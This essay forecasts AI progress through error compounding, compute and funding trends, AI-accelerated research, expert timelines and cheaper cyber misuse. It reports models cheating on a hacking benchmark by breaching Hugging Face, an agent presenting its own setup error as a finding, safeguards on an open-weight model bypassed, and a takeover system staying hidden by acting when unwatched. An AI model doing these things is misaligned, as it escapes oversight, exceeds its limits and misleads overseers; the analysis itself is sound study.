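| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same calculation applies to a list of requirements. If a model has a 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting all ten. So a model that meets two thirds of the requirements may be much less than two thirds of the way to replacing a human worker.

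Compounding also makes progress look sudden. Suppose each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index takes 100 steps and any error makes the project fail. A score of 2.5% then implies an error rate of 3.6% per step, and a score of 41.3% implies 0.9%. A fourfold cut in errors would account for the whole rise, and another fourfold cut would bring the score to about 80%. Compounding doesn't fully explain the jump, though. A score below 5% in mid-2026 implies an error rate of about 3%, so most of the improvement came in the last few months. The models may have improved that fast, or the mid-year figure may not have included the newest ones.

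Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice a mistake and go back. Their success depends on the rate of errors they fail to catch. If the 99% model catches half its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it catches nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks also suggest that bad luck isn't the only cause of failure. A model that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks some ability the task needs.

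### Unclear goals and work that is hard to check

To catch a mistake, an agent needs some sign that it has made one. A coding agent gets error messages and failed tests, but an agent gets no such signal when it makes a confusing chart or designs an experiment that can't answer the question. In the example above, the coding agent that catches nine in ten mistakes succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent that gets no feedback succeeds 37% of the time, even with the same number of steps and the same error rate. This may explain much of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between checkable and open-ended work.

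One of Astra's failures in the Epoch AI trial shows how this happens. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even if Astra had done every later step perfectly, the report would still have been wrong. An experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious of so many blank answers, but no software test would have flagged them.

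Models fail at other tasks because nobody has written down exactly what a good result is. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model put so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to follow it. A human designer given the same task made a simple chart, having learned from the job what to leave out.

Better models may make such failures harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about the use of AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he adds that it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that its weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A manager who can quickly correct an obvious error may still accept a polished report based on a flawed experiment.

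### Which scores matter for which risk

The misuse argument depends least on models being reliable. An attacker who can try many times at little cost may be satisfied with a 10% success rate, and in the earlier example, accepting that rate increases the length of task the model can handle from 4 hours to 36. If attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on one target may all fail for the same reason, but a criminal with thousands of possible victims can move on to the next. For this argument, scores on technical tasks are close to the right evidence, and failures at graphic design or research planning are only mildly reassuring. A 50% horizon may understate the danger, at least where failed attempts don't alert the victim.

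The argument that AI research could speed itself up depends on two kinds of evidence. Coding scores and time horizons help to predict how much engineering work AI will take over, and automating that work is enough for some acceleration. Showing that AI could replace researchers altogether requires testing it on open-ended research. The best current evidence comes from small trials, including Epoch AI's and one by Kirgis and colleagues, and the models failed in both of these. We can't predict how soon they will succeed from a rise of 14 points a year on the ECI.

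The Remote Labor Index and trials inside real organisations are more relevant to forecasts of mass job losses than the ECI or METR's time horizons. Ideally, both would include the cost of having people check the work.

An AI takeover would require a different kind of reliability, because a system that secretly worked against its owners would have to avoid exposure every time it acted. If each act had a 99% chance of going unnoticed, the system's chance of staying hidden through 100 acts would be only 37%, and a million copies would have far more chances to be caught. The system could improve its odds by acting rarely or when nobody was watching. None of the measures above directly tests the ability to stay hidden, so high scores and failed freelance projects are both weak evidence about whether a takeover would succeed.

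## Whether the trends will continue

Models have improved because developers train them with far more computing power each year and keep finding better ways to use it. Computing power requires money, chips and electricity. Training also requires data, and finding better methods requires research. These inputs grow at different rates and have different limits, and a shortage of any one could slow progress.

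### The five inputs

In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI examined the inputs and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It considered nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power the most likely causes of a slowdown. The table combines Epoch AI's growth rates with newer ones, and the dates in it are rough estimates.

| Input | Growth per year | Likely limit | When it could bind |
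|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3- to 4-fold (OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending) | Size of the economy | 2028 to 2030 |
| Chips | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | Factory and memory capacity | Around 2030 for the largest training runs |
| Power | 1.6-fold for all AI, 2.1-fold for frontier AI | Grid connections, then world supply | Locally at any time, globally in the 2030s |
| Data | 2.7-fold | Human-written text | Before 2030, unless synthetic data fills the gap |
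| Algorithms | About 3-fold | Computing for experiments, and harder problems | Unknown |

Chip supply limits the growth of training compute because it is growing more slowly. In 2025 the largest training run used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while it lasted. Training compute was growing at least fourfold a year and the stock of computing power only 2.3-fold. At those rates, a single run would need about 40% of the total by 2030. Epoch AI's latest estimate of growth in computing capacity is 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the 2030 share down to about 22%. It also reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, though one quarter is too short to show a trend. Developers can train for longer if they can't get more chips, but a run's share of the world's chips can't keep growing far into the 2030s, because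 developers also need chips for customers and experiments.

Electricity looks less restrictive on a world scale. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030 on current trends, though it thinks the share could exceed 2%. Growing 1.6-fold a year from 1.2%, the share would reach 10% in about 2034. Getting gigawatts to one site is the harder problem, so Epoch AI expects developers to spread large training runs across several data centres.

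The supply of training data is harder to assess. Under the Chinchilla rule, 1,000 times more compute calls for about 32 times more text, and developers may run out of good human writing before 2030. Epoch AI expects them to make up the difference with images, video and model-written text. They can, for instance, train a model on its own successful attempts at problems. This uses more compute instead of more human writing, but it works best where a computer can check the answers.

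### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, or about $40 billion at a yearly rate. If that rate kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $640 billion after two years, about 2% of the US economy, and $10 trillion after four, about a third. Spending growth has to slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

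Money doesn't seem to be the tightest constraint yet. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Stewart reported as $65 billion, is well above its spending on compute and has been growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. That pace can't last long either, because eightfold annual growth would take Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue from $105 billion to $6.7 trillion in two years.

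Compute can grow faster than spending because chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, compute can grow fourfold a year while spending grows 2.9-fold. Once spending stops growing, though, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year.

Some forecasters expect growth in training compute to slow after about 2028, when the largest projects will be too expensive to keep growing as fast. In one projection, the compute for pretraining the biggest models rises 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 (3.9-fold a year) and then 11-fold from 2028 to 2031 (2.2-fold a year). Developers would also run short of new text for the largest models by 2028 and have to train on the same text several times, which helps less each time.

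### What slower growth in compute would do

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms triple what developers get from each unit of it every year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth slows to 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic progress stays at 3-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year.

Ability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of compute's growth factor. If that factor fell from 12 to 4.2, progress would continue at ln(4.2)/ln(12) = 1.44/2.48, or 58%, of its old pace. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to the recent rise of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

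| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Pace of progress | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 100% | 14 |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 58% | 8 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 30% | 4 |
| 1.4-fold | 8.6-fold | 12-fold | 100% | 14 |

A slowdown of this kind would delay future systems less than many people might expect. If it began in January 2029, the models expected by the end of 2030 under the old trend would arrive around June 2032.

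The third row may be more realistic than the second. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that discovering new algorithms depends on growing compute. A funding freeze could therefore slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress. To cancel the slowdown, as in the last row, algorithmic progress would have to rise from 3-fold to 8.6-fold a year, which is almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

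### Why reinforcement learning may have been a one-time gain

Toby Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference, which is a reason to expect slower progress even if spending keeps growing. Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because the model gets so little feedback. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and the model may have to write 20,000 tokens before it gets one. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts.

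Developers could scale up such an inefficient method because they used very little compute on it at first. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising the reinforcement learning compute tenfold increases the total from 100 units to 109, which the company would hardly notice. Raising it tenfold again brings the total to 199. But a third tenfold increase brings the total to 1,099, so the company has to multiply its total training compute by about 5.5 to get the same gain that first took a 9% increase.

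*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, uses this reasoning to explain why growth in time horizons sped up after 2024, from about 3-fold a year to about 10-fold. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

Progress hasn't slowed so far. METR's November update still shows growth of about 10-fold a year, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend on Epoch AI's index. Ord may have been wrong about the returns from reinforcement learning, or they may have shrunk as he expected while another source of progress took over. AI doing AI research is the obvious candidate.

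### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most important evidence for a speed-up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

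The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models show a single jump and no other change in pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

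*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so the extra progress must have come from algorithms improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the work, so the work must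 have sped up four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Each step in this chain adds uncertainty, and the squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the implied speed-up would be far smaller. Kwa (2026) started from code output instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

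The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), arguing that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and a proof is only part of that. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models, which it can find out by running an experiment. A model could therefore make a great deal of progress by trying thousands of combinations of known ideas, without proposing a new theory. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

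### Evidence against a runaway loop

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested Patel's claim fairly directly. Recent frontier models were asked to invent a training method as good as one from a new paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and success was easy to measure, so this was the kind of problem Patel expects them to do well on. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method did.

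These are early results for one method, and 15% of a published advance might still be worth having if agents could produce it every week. The result is also compatible with METR's, because a person who already has a good idea can test it much faster with AI help, even if the AI would not have come up with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes this division of labour, in which agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

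In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that even full automation would make progress run away. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each 1% gain in AI ability leads to a further gain of g%, then g²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − g)%, and progress runs away only if g reaches 1. Naam's estimate puts g between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would make progress only 11 to 25% faster.

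Naam published his essay in September, before METR's report, and partly based his argument on the absence of any signs of acceleration. If AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is what 80% of METR's increase comes to, g in this simple model would be about 0.4, and the loop would need to be about two and a half times as strong to run away. That is still well below the threshold but much closer to it than Naam thought, and g could rise as AI takes over more of the work. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

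Ord similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that for growth to shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date, the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next has to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 20% less time. The infinite series of generations would then take 30 months in total. But if no generation can take less than a month, because the model has to be trained, the growth rate levels off at one doubling a month after about eight generations.

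Ord's result rules out a mathematical singularity under those conditions, but it does little to address the concern that there may not be enough time to test new systems. A doubling every month is still a 4,096-fold increase in a year.

*Lossy self-improvement* makes a less mathematical case for slower progress. It argues that although models will become central to building their successors, friction will increase with scale. As companies add agents and compute, more of the work would be lost or repeated, and progress would look closer to linear than exponential. The METR figures are evidence against this for the past year, though friction could still increase.

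There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but little evidence that it can do the research alone. In the earlier example, a speed-up that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would cancel the whole loss from slower compute growth. It is less certain that the speed-up would last through a real shortage of compute, because the agents need compute for their experiments too.

### How past forecasts have done

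For the last few years, forecasts based on trends have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and forecasts based on judgment have been less accurate still. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of it happening as early as it did, and the specialists gave 8.6%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

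Extending a measured trend gave a better forecast, but it was still too low. METR's time horizon for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about four minutes. At the earlier rate of tripling each year, the horizon would have reached about four hours by November 2026. METR's latest figure is ten times longer, at about a working week, though METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

Trend forecasts also miss abilities that have no trend yet. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task where scaling had so far brought little improvement. A year later, AI systems were proving hundreds of such theorems.

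This record is strongly biased, because almost all these questions concern mathematics and other work with checkable answers. It gives sceptics good reason to expect higher benchmark scores, but it is much weaker evidence about how models will perform in law firms or hospitals, where nobody has a long series of measurements to extend.

A forecast can depend as much on the shape of the curve as on the data. Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An exponential curve through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in mid-November and then rises past it, which is impossible for a share. A logistic curve, the S-shape that shares usually follow, reaches 90% in about February 2027. Benjamin Todd, in an extrapolation quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Claude to lead internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly to be close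 to full automation by the end of that year. The exponential forecast has already failed, since people were still setting the priorities at the end of November, and the other two forecasts are months apart.

### One smooth curve, several methods

Language models have improved through a series of different methods, although a steady line on a chart suggests a single process that will continue by itself. Developers first made models bigger, then trained them on more text for their size, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. Now they also use AI agents to do part of the research. Each method brings fast gains at first and smaller ones later, so the overall trend stays smooth only if a new method arrives before the gains from the last one shrink.

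A trend based on hundreds of models may therefore provide only about four independent pieces of evidence that the next method will arrive in time. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of another success after n successes and no failures is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes give an 83% chance that the next method will arrive on time, and a 71% chance that the next two both will. The count of four is debatable, but anyone extending the trend to 2030 should allow for a fair chance that it breaks.

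New methods can also speed up progress. Reasoning models, for example, more than doubled the yearly rise on the capabilities index. Epoch AI notes that many researchers had predicted the need for something like them, and that the method worked only once models were large enough. More compute may likewise make the next discovery more likely. This is one reason to expect inputs such as compute to remain a useful guide to progress, even though nobody can predict what the next method will be.

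### Why an expert panel says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters gives much later dates than most people who extend trends. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts, whose middle range runs from 2039 to 2065.

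Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance does not pass 50% until about 2057.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model from Epoch AI that extrapolates compute and scaling laws. With its default settings, the model gave a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of arrival by 2050. Epoch AI's staff did not treat those settings as their considered view.

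Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform professionals in every such occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI does this. If AI reached that standard in occupations at an even pace between 2028 and 2050, it would outperform the professionals in half of them by 2039, but the panel's answer would still be 2050. The system also has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The cost limit would probably add little time. If the first such system cost 100 times as much as a person and its price fell 13-fold a year, it would meet the limit in 14 months.

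The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic, and both groups already expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The experts gave a 35% chance that its effect by then would be at least as large as agriculture's, so they thought AI could transform society well before it outperformed professionals at everything.

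Another difference is that panel members don't have to take any trend at face value. They can give weight to tasks that no benchmark covers and to past technologies that took decades to spread. On questions with a measured trend, this caution has made their forecasts less accurate. They expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in about 2030, but by Naam's reading of the benchmark trend, the best model had passed 26 hours by September 2026.

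This makes 2050 seem late to me as a central guess, but the panel's errors on time horizons don't apply directly to professions that have no measured trend.

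## Whether cheaper capability leads to more harm

If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, work that costs $100,000 today will cost about $600 in two years. Far more people will be able to afford it, including some who want to rob or injure others. How much damage they do will depend on how much an attack earns and how well their targets have protected themselves by then. There is much less evidence on these two factors than on prices.

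### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of the falling cost of training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so the companies already in the lead get better models too. Both effects come from better chips, which do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms, which get more performance from each calculation.

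Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill costs $100 million this year, and each dollar buys ten times as much training every year. In two years, a group with $1 million can train a model with the same skill. By then, the first developer's $100 million buys what $10 billion would have bought at the start, so that developer will probably also be the first to train a model with the next dangerous skill. Measured costs have fallen more slowly than in this example, but the falls are still large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year.

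Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the companies with the largest budgets and to spread later. Society can use the delay to prepare, and the leading companies can use their better models to build defences. Better models help less with defence where performance has a ceiling. If a model can already break into a badly run network every time, a better model has no advantage at that task, and everyone else catches up. Some fields, such as biotechnology, may also favour the attacker so heavily that even a superior model can't protect people.

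Other people may be able to afford a capability much sooner than training costs suggest, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others pay only to run it. The developer can't take the parameters back after publishing them.

### Why cheap models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep raising their spending. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Loss follows a formula of the Chinchilla type:

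L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective compute used in training, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The table shows the formula's results for both developers.

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
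| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap between the leader and the meek developer is widest after 3.3 years. By the tenth year, the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer but can reduce its loss by almost nothing more, while the meek developer is still improving.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a user can run a model ten times larger for the same money, and under the Chinchilla rule, training a model that size takes 100 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens were converging with the best available models on one broad exam. Their data on models of a fixed size were inconclusive, and the gap between those models and the best may even have been growing.

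The weakest step in the argument is the inference from loss to danger. Models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. For example, very little text depends on knowing arithmetic, so being bad at it barely raises a model's loss. The paper also allows that convergence may fail for models trained by reinforcement learning, and in contests where each side looks for situations the other handles badly. Hacking is such a contest, so an attacker with a cheap model might keep losing to a company that defends itself with the best one.

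Most targets have no such defender, though. A criminal attacking an office server that nobody has updated for a year only needs a model good enough to break in, and it makes no difference how much better the leading models are.

### How long the wait is

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The lag may be somewhat longer in practical use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

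Newer estimates cover open-weight models of any size. The large ones need more hardware than most people own, but anyone can rent it. The dated findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* include a general comparison from May 2026 and one on hacking from October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run its own hacking tests in July, which it describes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

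| Date | Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | General ability, models for a home graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | General ability, all open-weight models | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, all open-weight models | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking, AISI's tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking, Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |

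The general lag may be longer than it looks. In May it was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year.

It is hard to say whether open models are catching up with closed ones at hacking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July result was an improvement for open models. But it warned that they might not repeat the jump that closed models had made in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models with similar abilities have now arrived. Their example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August. Barry's estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is less alarming. Counting back from August,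 it puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if open ones are seen as dangerous, but even Barry's estimate implies only a short wait before open models match Mythos Preview.

For misuse, the date when an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level matters more than the date when a closed one does. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and improve the model's safeguards. A developer can do none of this once a model's parameters are public. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

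### What an attack has to earn

A criminal who cares only about money will attack when the expected gain is larger than the cost:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 on model use per attempt and succeeds one time in ten. To break even, the criminal needs victims who would each lose at least $10,000. If the model's price falls 13-fold, that threshold falls to about $770, and people and small businesses that were previously unprofitable to attack become targets.

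Besides the cost of model use, an attempt may require human work to choose the victim, keep the scheme hidden and get the money out. The last column of the table adds $200 per attempt for this work.

| | Model cost per attempt | Smallest worthwhile gain | With $200 of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| After one year | $77 | $770 | $2,770 |
| After two years | $6 | $59 | $2,060 |

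If every attempt needs human work, the threshold never falls below $2,000, however cheap the model gets. If the criminal has to step in only after an attempt succeeds, the two-year figure is about $260. The amount and timing of the human work in an attack will therefore soon matter more than the price of tokens. Police can raise the cost of that work by making stolen money harder to move, even if they can do nothing about the models.

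A lower threshold would probably increase the number of victims much more than the total loss. Suppose 1,000 possible victims could each lose more than $10,000, the largest possible loss is $100 million, and each tenfold drop in the threshold multiplies the number of possible victims by ten. Lowering the threshold to $770 then raises the number worth attacking from 1,000 to 13,000, but the total amount at stake by only 28%, because the new victims have little to take. Their losses may still be very painful, and small organisations often have the weakest defences, which would raise the chance of success above one in ten.

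Cheaper tokens can also raise the chance of success directly, because a model that works for longer can do harder jobs. In tests by Lyptus Research, reported by the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same money buys five times as many tokens after seven and a half months. An attacker with a fixed budget could then attempt jobs about three times as long without a better model.

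The formula hardly applies to people with other motives. A government that wants another country's secrets could already afford to hire hackers, so a lower price changes its plans less than it changes a gang's. Someone who wants to kill a great many people may not care about the cost at all, and more often lacks skill or materials than money.

### The price of hacking in tests

The best evidence that hacking is getting cheaper comes from AISI, which compared costs within two pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall, or about 15-fold a year. In the other pair, the cost fell about 45-fold, from $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 to 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later.

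These figures help fill a gap, since the earlier estimate for software engineering was too uncertain to show whether costs had fallen. But they cover only two pairs of models, and tasks that both models in a pair solve every time are probably easy. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 cost about half as much per run as the Claude models but stalled after about a third of the steps, so the lower cost would not help an attacker who needed to complete the break-in.

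By December, successful attacks had become cheap, at least under test conditions. In the AISI test described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into an undefended simulated network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The model's safeguards were off, and it had some extra starting access. If breaking into a defended network cost 50 times as much, an attacker would spend $8,400, which is too much for petty theft but very little compared with the ransom a large company might pay. The test doesn't show whether the model would succeed at all against active defenders.

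GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, also succeeded. If open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind, an open-weight model could do the same in the spring of 2027, and no company would be able to switch it off.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working attacks in a closed test on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model's providers did nothing to stop the attacks.

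The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or at least $17,000 per version on average. Preparation is mostly a one-off cost, however, so over a year of weekly releases the average would drop to about $3,000. They also spent around $100,000 on Google Chrome and never succeeded. Better prompts or a stronger model might change that, but for now the target's security matters more than the price of the model.

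### Harm outside the tests

In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

This is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but it can't rule out a smaller increase. If about 10% of people report an incident in each of two polls of 1,000, the difference between the polls has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. A real rise from 10% to 12%, or a fifth more victims, could easily go undetected. Three months is also a short time for criminals to change how they work. And a poll of adults doesn't count attacks on hospitals or companies, where a single break-in can do far more damage.

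The security firm VulnCheck had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The damage may not have doubled, because one exploited flaw can affect a handful of victims or millions.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI.

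| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out at least part of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Reports in 2026 are running at about 200 a year, 2.5 times as many as in 2025. Some of this growth must come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI, and only about half of all the cases count as confirmed. The more worrying change, shown in the last column, is that AI did some of the attacking itself in 45% of reported cases in 2026, up from 16% in 2025. Extra attention could explain part of that increase too, but probably not all of it.

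The polls and the incident reports are compatible, because a few hundred operations a year could hardly affect a national poll unless each reached a very large number of people.

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a more capable unreleased model, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Epoch AI, the models were trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark and used at least three previously unknown flaws. The incident involved no criminals and did not result from cheap access. The models belonged to one of the world's best-funded AI developers. Pilz and colleagues expected new dangers to appear first at such companies.

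### Cheap defence and slow repairs

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Epoch AI counts the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations disclose. The monthly total reached about 2,500 in July 2026, compared with a record of about 490 before Mythos Preview. Some of the increase reflects greater interest in looking for flaws. Much of the increase is good news, because software makers can only fix the flaws they know about.

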